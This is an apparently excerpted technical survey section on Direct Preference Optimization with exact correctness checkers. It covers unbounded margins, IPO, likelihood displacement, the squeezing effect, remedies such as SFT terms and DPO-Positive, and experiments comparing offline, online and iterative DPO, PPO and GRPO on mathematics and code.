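Under the Bradley-Terry model, we can infer the size of the reward gap between two responses from how often the worse one wins. With an exact checker, the worse response never wins, however small the gap, so we can't infer the gap's size from the labels.

### A loss with no lowest point

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, worked out what follows. If $y^+$ always beats $y^-$, the Bradley-Terry model requires $\sigma(r(y^+)-r(y^-))=1$. The function $\sigma$ approaches 1 but never gets there, so the reward gap would have to be infinite. Putting that gap into the formula for the optimal policy gives

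$$\frac{\pi^*(y^-)}{\pi^*(y^+)}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^-)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+)}\,\exp\!\Big(-\frac{r(y^+)-r(y^-)}{\beta}\Big)=0$$

for every finite $\beta$. The ideal DPO policy never produces the losing response, however large a $\beta$ the developer chose to keep the policy near the reference model.

When voters split 80 to 20 on a pair, the average loss is lowest at a margin of $\log(0.8/0.2)\approx1.39$. At that margin, the odds of the better response against the worse one are about four times those under the reference model with $\beta=1$, and about a million times with $\beta=0.1$. When the split is 100 to 0, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows, from 0.0067 at a margin of 5 to 0.000045 at a margin of 10 and lower still beyond that.

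Human data often have the same defect. If each pair gets a single vote, the winner has won every comparison on record, even if a larger panel would have split 80 to 20. More votes would reveal the disagreement, but rerunning an exact checker always gives the same label. Turn-level pairs from branching are an exception because their labels come from noisy continuations. If the better action wins 69% of the untied comparisons and the same pair comes up often enough, the margin that minimizes the loss is only 0.81.

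RLHF with a separate reward model faces the same infinite target but is usually less affected by it. Developers regularise the reward model, which keeps its scores finite, so the KL penalty can still constrain the policy. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that DPO loses this protection by skipping the reward model. They tested this on a toy problem with three actions, where the data held one comparison of each pair and the first action beat both others. After 18,000 updates, DPO had put all the probability on the winner at every $\beta$ they tried. The probability of an action that never won a comparison fell to zero. They expect such actions to be common in real data, because the number of possible responses is enormous and many appear once and lose.

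### Finite targets: a 1/0 reward and IPO

With a reward of 1 or 0 and a KL penalty, by contrast, the optimal policy only multiplies the odds of a correct response by $e^{1/\beta}$. A success rate of 0.20 (odds of 0.25) rises to 0.40 at $\beta=1$ and to 0.65 at $\beta=0.5$. The DPO margin between any correct response and any incorrect one is then exactly 1, the difference between their rewards.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues propose a third option, Identity Preference Optimization (IPO). They start from a general objective, which maximises the average of some function $\Psi$ of the probability that a response beats a rival, again minus the KL penalty. RLHF and DPO correspond to $\Psi(q)=\log\frac{q}{1-q}$, the log-odds of winning. On that scale a rise from 99% to 99.9% is worth as much as a rise from 50% to 91%, and certainty is worth infinitely much. IPO uses the plain probability, $\Psi(q)=q$,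 which can't exceed 1. The loss that results is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}-\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^{2}\right]$$

The squared IPO loss is lowest when the two log-ratios differ by $1/(2\beta)$, or equivalently when the margin is 0.5. At $\beta=0.1$, a pair is at this minimum if the chosen response has gained 2 nats and the rejected response has lost 3. Separating the two responses further would lower the DPO loss but raise the IPO loss.

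For a policy that starts with a success rate of 20%, the three ideal solutions compare as follows:

| | 1/0 reward with KL penalty | IPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final margin of each pair | 1 | 0.5 | no limit |
| Success rate at $\beta=1$ | 40% | 29% | tends to 100% |
| Success rate at $\beta=0.5$ | 65% | 40% | tends to 100% |
| Success rate at $\beta=0.1$ | 99.98% | 97% | tends to 100% |

The DPO optimum has a success rate of 100%. Its penalised objective is very close to the maximum at $\beta=0.1$ but far below it at $\beta=1$. Moving all the probability onto correct responses adds 1.61 nats of KL divergence, so at $\beta=1$ the objective is $1-1.61=-0.61$, compared with 0.20 for the untrained model and a maximum of 0.30. A developer who sets $\beta$ high to limit how far the model changes therefore doesn't get that limit from the DPO optimum. The loss also doesn't determine how the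 policy divides its probability among the correct responses. Optimising the 1/0 objective keeps their proportions as they were, but a policy that always writes the same correct solution can reach an equally low DPO loss on right-against-wrong pairs.

The DPO column rests on assumptions that no real training run meets. The pairs must cover every combination of right and wrong responses that the reference model can produce, the policy must be able to set each probability independently, and training must run until the loss cannot decrease further.

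### Early stopping and missing responses

Early stopping matters because the factor $\sigma(-m)$ in the gradient shrinks quickly as the margin $m$ grows, from 0.5 at a margin of 0 to 0.27 at 1 and 0.0067 at 5. In a simplified model where each update raises the margin in proportion to this factor, going from 5 to 10 takes about 140 times as many updates as going from 0 to 5. A run therefore ends at a finite margin that depends on the learning rate and the number of updates as well as on $\beta$. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues accept early stopping as a form of regularisation, but it is imprecise, since the margins of easy pairs may have overshot by the time those of hard pairs have moved at all.

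It also means that $\beta$ matters in practice, though in a different way from the derivation. *$\xi$-DPO* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analyses $\beta$ as a filter. A large $\beta$ makes the push fade sooner on pairs that the policy already separates well, and strengthens it on pairs in the wrong order. The paper reproduces earlier results in which raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered a model's win rate from 43% to 33% when the two responses in each pair were close in quality, but raised it from 7% to 31% when they were far apart. Those results come from judged comparisons of chat responses, so the numbers may not carry over to checked answers, but they show that $\beta$ has some influence.

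Limited data weakens the argument more than early stopping does. Suppose three responses are possible and the pairs compare only the first two. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues show that infinitely many policies then minimise even the IPO loss, because it fixes only the ratio between the first two probabilities. If that ratio is 3 to 1, the three probabilities could be 72%, 24% and 4%, or 3%, 1% and 96%. Language models always have this problem, because only a few of the possible responses to a prompt are sampled, perhaps eight out of an enormous number.

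### How a chosen response loses probability

The policy that puts 96% on the third response has learned to rank the pair but almost never generates either response in it. Milder versions of this are common in DPO training. For example, if training at $\beta=0.1$ lowers the log-probability of the chosen response by 1 nat and that of the rejected response by 11, the margin is $0.1\times(-1+11)=1$ and the loss drops from 0.693 to 0.313, but the chosen response is only 0.37 times as likely as before.

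The ideal policy for the 1/0 reward has the same margin. From a 20% success rate, it raises the log-probability of each correct response by 1.6 nats and lowers that of each wrong one by 8.4, so the DPO loss is again 0.313 and doesn't distinguish the two outcomes. If the pairs covered all possible responses, the first outcome would be impossible, because the probabilities must add up to 1 and some responses would have to gain what the others lost. In practice, text outside the pairs gains that probability.

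Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, gave likelihood displacement its name. They define it over a whole dataset, as a fall in the average log-probability of the chosen responses while the loss also falls. The gradient explains how it arises. Write $g^+$ and $g^-$ for the gradients of the log-probabilities of the chosen and the rejected response. A small update with learning rate $\eta$ moves the weights along $g^+-g^-$, which changes the chosen response's log-probability by approximately

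$$\eta\,\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big(\|g^+\|^2-\langle g^+,g^-\rangle\big)$$

The first term is the direct increase in the chosen response's probability. The second arises because both responses depend on the same weights, so lowering the rejected response's probability can also lower the chosen one's. *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (2024) calls this coupling gradient entanglement. The chosen response loses probability whenever the inner product $\langle g^+,g^-\rangle$ is larger than $\|g^+\|^2$. For example, if $\|g^+\|^2=4$, $\|g^-\|^2=9$ and $\langle g^+,g^-\rangle=5$, the chosen response moves by $4-5=-1$ unit and the rejected one by $5-9=-4$, so the margin still grows by 3.

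An inner product that large requires the network to process the two responses similarly and $g^-$ to have a larger norm than $g^+$. The rejected response tends to have the larger gradient when it is longer or less likely. With a checker and a token limit, wrong answers are often the longer ones.

With human preferences, it is unclear how worrying a fall in the chosen response's probability is. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (Viano, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) points out that a preference alone doesn't show whether both responses were good, both were bad, or one was good and one bad. If both were bad, the policy should make both less likely. A pass-or-fail checker removes this ambiguity because every pair contains one response that passed and one that failed. When the chosen response's probability falls, the policy therefore becomes less likely to produce a correct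 response, unless other correct responses gain the lost probability.

### Where the probability goes

Razin and colleagues began with the smallest case they could build. A model reads a statement and replies with one token to say whether it agrees. After a round of SFT they ran DPO on one prompt with one pair of tokens. The chosen token lost probability in every run:

| Model | Chosen over rejected | Probability of the chosen token | Among the tokens that gained |
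|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | "yes" in other spellings |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | "sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | "No" after a space, but also "Yes" |

The figures are the lowest values reached during training, averaged over ten prompts. Razin and colleagues call displacement benign when probability shifts to responses as good as the chosen one, such as "yes" for "Yes", and catastrophic when it shifts to much worse ones. The experiment rules out several earlier explanations that attributed displacement to long responses or conflicts between many training examples, because the model trained on only one example, with one-token chosen and rejected responses. Skipping the SFT step or replacing DPO with IPO gave similar results.

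They attribute this to the geometry of the model's output layer, which stores a vector for every token. A token's score is the inner product of its vector with the network's current internal state. Training on one pair moves that state in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's. Any other token gains in proportion to how well its vector lines up with this difference.

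A one-dimensional example shows how training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" can favor "Yes". On a line from denial to agreement, "Never" is at −3, "No" at −2 and "Yes" at +2. The step from "Never" to "No" points toward agreement. Moving the model's state one unit in that direction changes the three scores by −3, −2 and +2, so "No" gains on "Never", but "Yes" gains on both. Real vectors have thousands of dimensions, but Razin and colleagues often found the same pattern in them, with a large part of the difference between the chosen and rejected tokens' vectors unrelated to the chosen token.

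For longer responses, they derived a similarity measure that can be computed before training, the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. With $H^+$ and $H^-$ for the sums of the network's internal states over the tokens of the two responses,

$$\mathrm{CHES}=\langle H^+,H^-\rangle-\|H^+\|^2$$

This score has the same form as the condition on the gradients. They trained models on groups of 512 pairs from a chat dataset, with scores that differed between groups. Chosen responses lost more probability in groups with higher scores, without exception, and gained probability in the lowest-scoring groups. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other, which Pal and colleagues suggested in 2024 as a warning sign, did not predict the losses in these tests. Pairs with high scores often had a longer rejected response, as the gradient condition would suggest.

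This effect made two chat models less safe in an experiment by Razin and colleagues. The models already refused most dangerous requests. The researchers sampled two responses to each such request and labeled refusals as better than compliance. In over 70% of the pairs both responses were refusals, so a reward model picked the winner. DPO lowered the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 74.4% to 33.4% and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8%, although every training prompt called for a refusal. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised the refusal rates instead.

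A checker would have discarded most of those harmful pairs as ties. Pairs with one refusal and one compliant response, the analogue of one right and one wrong answer, tended to have lower scores and cause less displacement. That is mildly reassuring for checkable tasks, but two solutions to an arithmetic problem can be nearly identical apart from a digit, and the label doesn't measure how similarly the network represents them. Where the probability goes also matters a lot in mathematics, because only a few responses to a problem are correct. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) notes this in its overview of the literature, and adds that several earlier papers found that DPO tended to make mathematics and reasoning worse.

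### The squeezing effect

Yi Ren and Danica Sutherland (2024) reached a related result from another direction, by asking how one update on one example changes the model's predictions elsewhere. Their formula, which *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) restates in a paper on excessive refusals, splits the change into three factors:

$$\Delta\log\pi(\cdot\mid x')\approx-\eta\;\mathcal{A}(x')\;\mathcal{K}(x',x)\;\mathcal{G}(x,y)$$

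$\mathcal{G}$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the raw token scores on the training example. $\mathcal{K}$ measures how strongly the shared weights link those scores to the scores for another prompt $x'$. $\mathcal{A}$ converts changes in scores into changes in log-probabilities, keeping the sum of the probabilities at 1. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) applies this framework to SFT, DPO and GRPO.

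The trouble starts with pushing down a token that is already unlikely. Lowering its log-probability by gradient descent lowers its own score and raises every other token's score in proportion to that token's current probability. Suppose four tokens have probabilities of 70%, 19%, 10% and 1%, and a large update pushes down the last one:

| Token | Before | Change in score | After |
|---|---|---|---|
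| A | 70% | +0.70 | 80.4% |
| B | 19% | +0.19 | 13.1% |
| C | 10% | +0.10 | 6.3% |
| D (pushed down) | 1% | −0.99 | 0.2% |

Token D could lose at most one percentage point of probability, but token A gained more than ten, nearly all from B and C, which the update did not target. This is the squeezing effect, in which lowering the probability of unlikely text concentrates the policy on the text that was already most likely. If A starts a wrong answer and B a right one, the update shifts probability from the right answer to the wrong one.

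At the first token where two responses differ, DPO avoids this. Both tokens follow the same text, so the proportional terms cancel, leaving only a push of +1 on the chosen token and −1 on the rejected one. At later tokens, the two responses follow different texts, so the terms no longer cancel. The rejected response is then squeezed on its own, and $\mathcal{K}$ carries the effect over to similar text, including the chosen response. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), a study of models that process images and text, traces the effect to easy negatives, which are rejected responses to which the model already assigns low probability. The factor $\sigma(-m)$ doesn't suppress such pairs at the start of training, because $m$ measures change since the reference model. A pair whose rejected response was always unlikely still begins with a margin of zero and gets the full push. Rejected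 responses that came from another model or a corruption rule are likely to be easy negatives.

### Shared beginnings and different endings

One solution to the pencil problem reads "17 × 6 = 102, and 8 more makes 110" and another reads "17 × 6 = 112, and 8 more makes 120". They are identical before the middle digit of the product, and this shared beginning drops out of the gradient. According to *TAB-PO*, DPO therefore gives no direct help if the model is unsure of a token in that beginning, even though the token appears in a correct answer.

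The mistake is in the middle digit, and DPO pushes that digit in the right direction. The words "and 8 more makes" come next in both responses, but after different numbers, so their gradients need not cancel. Pal and colleagues argued that the remaining gradient tends to hurt. Suppose the model gives "and" a probability of 95% after the correct product and 80% after the wrong one. The upward push on its score is $1-0.95=0.05$ and the downward push is $1-0.80=0.20$. To the extent that the network treats the two contexts alike, "and" becomes less likely after a correct product. Each such drop is small, but a long solution has hundreds of tokens after the first difference. The DPO loss sets no minimum for their probabilities, a problem that *TAB-PO* calls preferred-token erosion.

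*Aligning Where It Matters* (Zang Li, 2026) analyses the same structure in recommendation systems, where a language model names an item with a short code whose first parts carry most of the meaning. Tokens after the first differing token, the critical one, distort the size of the DPO margin and can turn the gradient away from the critical choice. Suppose $\beta=0.1$ and the later tokens contribute 30 nats to the gap between the log-ratios, while the policy has learned nothing about the critical token. The margin $m$ is then 3 and $\sigma(-m)$ has dropped from 0.5 to about 0.05, so the critical token gets about a tenth of its original gradient weight. The proposed fix, Critical-Branch DPO, applies the loss only at the critical token and guarantees that the margin there increases. It improved recommendations on two datasets.

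Whether this would help with reasoning depends on where the two solutions first differ. In the pencil example, they first differ at the decisive digit, but two independently sampled solutions usually differ within the first few words, as when one begins "First" and the other "Let's". Training on that token alone would teach the policy almost nothing. Pivotal token search avoids this problem by finding the decisive token first, which takes a lot of compute. Even if the margin at one token grows, the probability of the chosen token can fall, as it did in the experiments with "No" and "Never".

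Less drastic methods keep the whole response and change how much each token counts. *GAW-PO* (2026) gives each rejected token a weight between 0 and 1, and lowers it where penalising the token appears to damage the preferred behaviour. *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2026) instead cuts both responses to the length of the shorter one, which gives early tokens more influence in training and gained up to 11.8 points on a chat benchmark. For checkable problems, cutting could remove the error or the final answer.

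### Remedies and their limits

The simplest remedy for displacement adds an SFT term on the chosen response:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}-\frac{\alpha}{|y^+|}\log\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)$$

Here $|y^+|$ is the number of tokens in the chosen response and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the added imitation term. DPO's coefficient on the chosen response's gradient shrinks as the margin grows, but the added term's coefficient stays constant. With $\beta=0.1$, $\alpha=1$ and a 40-token response, the DPO coefficient starts at 0.05 and the added one is 0.025. At a margin of 3, the DPO coefficient has fallen to 0.005, so the imitation term dominates.

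In the earlier example, the gradients have squared lengths of 4 and 9 and an inner product of 5. Without the extra term, the chosen response's log-probability changes by $0.05\times4-0.05\times5=-0.05$. With it, the change is $0.075\times4-0.05\times5=+0.05$, and the rejected response's log-probability still falls. The term also trains the shared beginning of the two responses, which DPO does not train. However, it makes the policy imitate everything in the chosen text, including any muddled step that the checker let through. In Razin and colleagues' safety test, the term prevented the collapse in refusals but increased refusals less than filtering the pairs did. Other researchers have tested the term on mathematics.

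DPO-Positive, from Pal and colleagues, intervenes only when something has gone wrong. It subtracts a penalty inside the loss if the chosen response has become less likely than it was under the reference model:

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(m-\beta\lambda\,\max\!\Big(0,\;\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}\Big)\right)$$

For the earlier pair, in which the chosen response lost 1 nat of log-probability and the rejected response lost 11, setting $\lambda=5$ gives a penalty of $0.1\times5\times1=0.5$ and raises the loss from 0.313 to 0.474. The policy can reduce this loss fastest by raising the probability of the chosen response. Once that probability is back at its original level, the penalty vanishes and ordinary DPO resumes. The penalty depends on the probability of the whole response, so one token can still lose probability if others make up for it. Neither DPO-Positive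 nor the SFT term gives the margin a finite target.

By contrast, IPO fixes the runaway margin but not displacement, since a target gap of 5 nats can be met whether the chosen response's log-probability rose by 2 nats or fell by 2. *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics Beyond Likelihood Displacement* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) finds that many margin-based losses push in the same local directions and differ only in how they weight the two responses, so swapping one for another is unlikely to remove displacement. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex $f$-Divergences* (2026) instead replaces the KL divergence in the objective from which DPO is derived.

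The loss in *$\xi$-DPO* also has a finite target. Fan and colleagues take the average log-probability per token of the chosen response, subtract that of the rejected response, and divide by the absolute value of their sum, which keeps the result between −1 and 1. In their training curves, the chosen response gained probability, whereas both responses lost probability under a comparable method. The formula doesn't guarantee that gain, because averages of −0.4 and −0.6 give a ratio of 0.2, and so do −0.8 and −1.2, where both responses have become much less likely.

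Graded ratings restore the information that a bare win leaves out. Viano and colleagues assume that the data include an estimate $\Delta\hat r$ of how much better the chosen response is. One of their methods, RDPO, shifts the margin by an amount proportional to this estimate. With error-free labels the shifted loss still has no lowest point. Another, ML-RDPO, adds a squared error:

$$-\log\sigma(m)+\frac{(\Delta\hat r-m)^2}{2V}$$

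where $V$ is small if the ratings are trustworthy. A checker supplies $\Delta\hat r=1$ for free. With $V=1$ the best margin is about 1.23, and as $V$ shrinks it approaches 1, the target of the 1/0 reward under a KL penalty. An environment with partial credit can supply a different gap for each pair.

Ratings also have a statistical advantage. The standard error bound for DPO contains the factor $e^{4R}$, where $R$ is the largest possible reward. Going from $R=1$ to $R=2$ multiplies the number of pairs the bound requires by more than 200. When one response always wins, no finite $R$ fits the labels, and the bound guarantees nothing. Viano and colleagues prove that accurate ratings avoid the exponential factor and that moderate rating errors do limited harm. Their experiments used chat benchmarks with model judges, where RDPO came first and ML-RDPO second on average, so the case for using ratings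 on checkable tasks is still only theoretical.

Fresh samples address the cause of displacement most directly, because they bring the missing responses into the data. Suppose training has moved 30% of the probability to a wrong answer that no stored pair contains. Offline DPO will never detect this. With fresh sampling, a group of eight contains that answer 94% of the time, the checker fails it, and it becomes a rejected response. If the probability moved to another correct solution instead, the checker passes it and no harm is done. Rejected responses also come from the current policy, which makes easy negatives rarer. The unlimited margin matters less too, because training slows down by itself as the success rate rises. At a success rate of 99%, 92% of groups of eight produce no pairs.

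The samples have to be regenerated as the model trains, though. Razin and colleagues' safety test used pairs of the model's own responses, but the model had written them all before training began.

### Large models and short runs

These results do not show how often the failures occur when a developer trains a large model briefly. The mathematics gives the direction of a small step, but the total effect of a few thousand steps depends on magnitudes it does not determine. Razin and colleagues derived their theorems by assuming that training could adjust each of the network's internal states freely, and by following infinitely small updates on a single preference pair. Their score nevertheless predicted displacement in real models of up to 8 billion parameters. They say it is hard to characterise in general which responses will gain probability.

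Practitioners have moved toward settings where the theoretical optimum is far away. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook, reports that DPO became widely useful only after developers found that it needed surprisingly low learning rates. Many released models have since used DPO. Razin and colleagues take such successes as a sign that displacement is often benign in general instruction-following.

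The log-probability of the chosen responses is easy to record during training, but it doesn't show by itself whether displacement is harmful. A problem may have thousands of correct solutions that differ in wording. If the policy switches to a terser style while its success rate rises from 20% to 90%, every stored solution may become less likely, including the correct ones. The log-probability curve will then look the same as in a run where the probability went to wrong answers. Sampling new responses and running the checker on them distinguishes the two cases.

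## Controlled experiments on mathematics and code

Researchers test whether DPO on checked responses makes a model better at solving problems by training copies of the same model in different ways and giving every copy the same test. Mathematics and programming suit these experiments because a program can check the responses. The first studies, in 2024, produced conflicting results.

### Early results

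The largest gains came with a modified loss. *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (Pang, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) started from Llama-2-70B-Chat and the roughly 7,500 training problems of GSM8K, a dataset of school word problems. In each round, the current model generated 30 solutions to every problem and a program checked the final answers. Pang and colleagues added the dataset's human-written solution to the correct ones, so that every problem had at least one, and made ten pairs per problem, leaving 55,000 to 60,000 after filtering. They then minimised the DPO loss plus the SFT term on the chosen response, with $\beta=0.1$ and $\alpha=1$. The resulting model was used both to generate solutions and as the reference model in the next round.

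They ran similar experiments on the competition problems of MATH and on ARC-Challenge, which contains multiple-choice science questions. The scores are percentages of correct answers:

| Training | GSM8K | MATH | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 12.5 | 77.8 |
| SFT on the chosen responses | 65.2 | 16.8 | 79.8 |
| Plain DPO | 61.8 | 12.4 | 82.8 |
| Plain DPO after that SFT | 60.3 | 10.5 | 83.5 |
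| DPO with the SFT term, one round | 73.1 | 17.7 | 84.8 |
| Two rounds | 78.0 | 19.9 | 86.2 |
| Three rounds | 81.1 | 20.8 | 86.7 |

On GSM8K, plain DPO did worse than simple imitation of the chosen responses, and on MATH it did not improve the score. Adding an SFT term to the DPO loss raised the GSM8K score by 11 points. The chosen responses lost probability during training without this term (likelihood displacement) but gained probability with it. Likelihood displacement explains the MATH result less well, because the chosen responses there gained a little probability even under plain DPO. The combined loss also beat imitation alone by less than a point on MATH, so most of the first round's gain there may have come from imitation.

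Adding rounds helped more than adding pairs. Doubling the number of pairs in the first GSM8K round gave 74.8%, while a second round gave 78.0%. The second round used both a new reference model and new responses, so the comparison doesn't show which of the two mattered. A fourth round added only half a point. On ARC-Challenge, the number of pairs fell from about 20,000 to 11,000 and then 5,000, because the model no longer made mistakes on many of the questions.

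The original model could achieve some of the improvement without training. Taking the majority answer from 32 samples raised its GSM8K score from 55.6% to 70.7%, an increase more than half as large as the gain from four rounds of training.

Lai, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Step-DPO*, had a different explanation for DPO's weak results on long solutions. Most wrong solutions start well, they argue, so rejecting the whole text also penalises the good steps before the first error. Their method compares single steps:

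1. The model solves problems step by step, and a checker keeps the solutions with wrong final answers.
2. GPT-4 or a person finds the first wrong step, which becomes the rejected response.
3. The model continues several times from just before that step. If a continuation reaches the right answer, its first step becomes the chosen response.

The comparison of DPO and Step-DPO used 5,000 preference pairs for each method. On MATH, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 54.8% after SFT, 55.0% after DPO and 55.8% after Step-DPO. A 72-billion-parameter model scored 61.7%, 62.5% and 64.1%. The MATH test has 5,000 problems, so each score has a standard error of about 0.7 points, and the differences for the smaller model could be chance. The result for the larger model is more convincing. Step-DPO on the full set of 10,000 pairs raised the larger model's score to 64.7%. For the smaller model, using steps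 corrected by GPT-4 as the chosen responses gave 55.1%, compared with 55.8% for steps the model generated itself, though this gap is also small.

Step-DPO is only partly a test of DPO with a checker, because it relies on the judgement of people or GPT-4 to find the first wrong step. Xu, Mao and colleagues, in *Full-Step-DPO*, criticise this reliance and instead train a network to score each step. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reruns Step-DPO with labels from a network trained on sampled completions. This uses the checker again, since a step counts as correct if completions from it reach the right answer. A survey, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), describes other substitutes for human or GPT-4 judgement, including tree search and a method that changes a suspect step to see whether it caused the failure.

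*GPO* (2025) also concentrates training on critical steps, and its DPO version beat plain DPO on all seven reported scores, by 1 to 7 points. The paper includes a theorem about step-level pairs labeled according to each step's advantage $A$, which is how much the step raises the expected result. DPO on these pairs has the same optimum as imitating the reference model's own steps, with each step weighted by $e^{A/\beta}$. If $\beta=0.5$, a step that raises the chance of success by 20 percentage points gets about 1.5 times the weight of a step that doesn't change it.

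Corrupted digits need neither a judge nor any sampling. Lahlou, Abubaker and Hacid (2024), in *PORT*, took the human-written solutions in GSM8K and split them into about 34,000 steps. Each step that contained a number became a chosen response. For the rejected response, they replaced every digit in the step with a random one. Falcon2-11B, their main model, went through SFT on the correct steps and then DPO on the pairs:

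| Test | Base model | After SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 54.7 | 55.4 | 58.9 |
| AQuA (algebra, multiple choice) | 31.5 | 30.7 | 35.0 |
| ARC-Challenge | 76.1 | 75.6 | 76.0 |
| Joining the last letters of words | 16.7 | 17.3 | 18.7 |

The gain on GSM8K is notable given how crude the errors were, and Mistral-7B also improved. Falcon2-11B reached 59.3% with three corrupted versions of each step. Rejected steps from a weaker language model worked less well, even though Lahlou and colleagues corrupted the digits in those too. The score was 56.1% with steps from Llama-7B and 53.7% with steps from the smaller Gemma-2B, which was below the base model's score.

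Lahlou and colleagues offer only thin evidence that the improvement carries over to tasks outside the training data. On AQuA, the rise after SFT amounts to 11 of 254 questions, and the rise on the last-letter task is within sampling error. Their comparison of losses is more useful. IPO has a finite target, which ought to suit error-free labels, but it reached only 56.4% on GSM8K against 58.9% for DPO. DPO's unlimited margin did no visible harm in this short run.

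### Failures on code

The worst results for DPO came from programming. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024), Xu, Fu and colleagues trained Code Llama models on APPS, a collection of programming problems with test cases. After SFT, they trained one copy of each model with PPO, giving a reward of 10 if its program passed every test and 0 otherwise. They trained another copy with several rounds of DPO. For each problem, this copy wrote five programs, which the tests sorted into correct and incorrect. If none passed, they used a correct solution from the dataset as the chosen response.

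These are the percentages of introductory problems for which at least one of five programs passed:

| Parameters | SFT | Iterative DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 30.0 | 20.9 | 29.4 |
| 13 billion | 33.7 | 33.0 | 36.4 |
| 34 billion | 38.6 | 34.2 | 44.4 |

DPO made every model worse. On competition-level problems, the largest model scored 3.9% after SFT, 3.7% after DPO and 9.1% after PPO. DPO fell further behind on CodeContests, a harder collection. After one epoch of DPO on pairs of correct and incorrect programs from the dataset, the model wrote meaningless fragments and solved no problems. Iterative DPO solved 3.2%, SFT 15.2% and PPO 22.4%.

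Xu and colleagues stress that the labels were nearly perfect, so label errors can't explain the failure. They blame the difference between the text in the preference pairs and the text the policy writes. On APPS, they may have widened this difference by using solutions from the dataset when the model produced no correct one. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time has a 23% chance of at least one success in five tries, so on hard problems most chosen responses came from the dataset, while the rejected ones came from the model. DPO can lower its loss on such pairs by learning to distinguish the two sources, even if it learns nothing about correct code. Pang and colleagues also used human solutions, but they had 30 samples per problem, many of them correct.

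PPO's better results also depended on tuning. With the largest model, a basic version using batches of 64 scored 18.0% on the introductory problems, far below iterative DPO. Normalising the advantages raised this to 38.1%, larger batches to 42.3%, and a reference model that slowly followed the policy to 44.4%.

### Old and fresh responses

Lanchantin and colleagues at Meta tested how much it matters that offline DPO learns from old responses. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on math problems from the NuminaMath dataset, keeping 261,440 that had checkable answers. For DPO training, they randomly picked one correct and one incorrect response from each group of responses to a problem.

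In the semi-online and online DPO runs, the generator received the policy's latest weights after every 100, 10 or 1 updates. GRPO trained on groups of eight fresh responses. Lanchantin and colleagues tested the results on Math500 (500 problems from MATH), on 1,980 NuminaMath problems that they had held back, and on AMC23, a set of about 40 competition problems. They sampled 50 solutions per problem and averaged the accuracy:

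| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 33.9 | 23.7 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 28.8 |
| Semi-online DPO, refresh every 100 updates | 58.9 | 39.3 | 35.1 |
| Semi-online DPO, refresh every 10 updates | 57.2 | 39.4 | 31.4 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 39.6 | 32.9 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 33.6 |

Offline DPO gained 6 points on Math500, and online DPO gained 11. The standard errors on Math500 are between 1.1 and 1.6 points, so the scores in the last four rows are practically equal. On AMC23 the standard errors are around 5 points, so that column is of little use for ranking the methods. These errors come from repeated sampling of answers, and a second training run might differ by more.

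All the runs used the same starting model, problems, checker, learning rate, batch size and limit of 2,048 tokens per response. However, the reference model stayed frozen in offline DPO but was updated along with the generator in semi-online and online DPO, so some of the 5-point advantage of fresh responses could come from updating the reference model.

A parallel experiment on chat helps separate the effect of fresh responses from that of a moving reference model. A learned reward model picked the best and worst response to each prompt, and the reference model stayed frozen in every run. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests with GPT-4o as the judge, the original model scored 27.8. Offline DPO raised the score to 38.2, refreshing every 10 updates to 43.0, refreshing every 5 updates to 49.8, and online DPO to 50.4. Fresh responses therefore help even when the reference model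 is frozen, at least when a reward model picks the responses to compare. Refreshing every 100 updates was too unstable to use on this task, although it had worked well on mathematics.

The comparison with GRPO is less controlled than the one between DPO runs. GRPO learned from all eight responses to a problem, while DPO learned from two. GRPO also used a frozen reference model and a weaker penalty for drifting from it. On chat benchmarks, GRPO scored higher on Arena-Hard, with 54.3, and online DPO scored higher on AlpacaEval. The results give no reason to prefer either method for accuracy, but DPO needs less memory in the training step because it holds two responses per problem instead of a whole group.

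Lanchantin and colleagues tried using more of the samples by pairing every correct response with every incorrect one, and also tried adding the GRPO loss to that version. Neither changed the results much. Sampling more responses per problem helped up to a point. GRPO scored 55.7% on Math500 with groups of 4, 58.1% with 8 and 57.6% with 12. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) found a similar pattern for iterative DPO with a Gemma model, which scored 49.2% on MATH with 6 samples per problem and 51.2% with either 12 or 30. In that study, training only on samples from the current policy scored 49.5%, lower than training on a mixture of sources.

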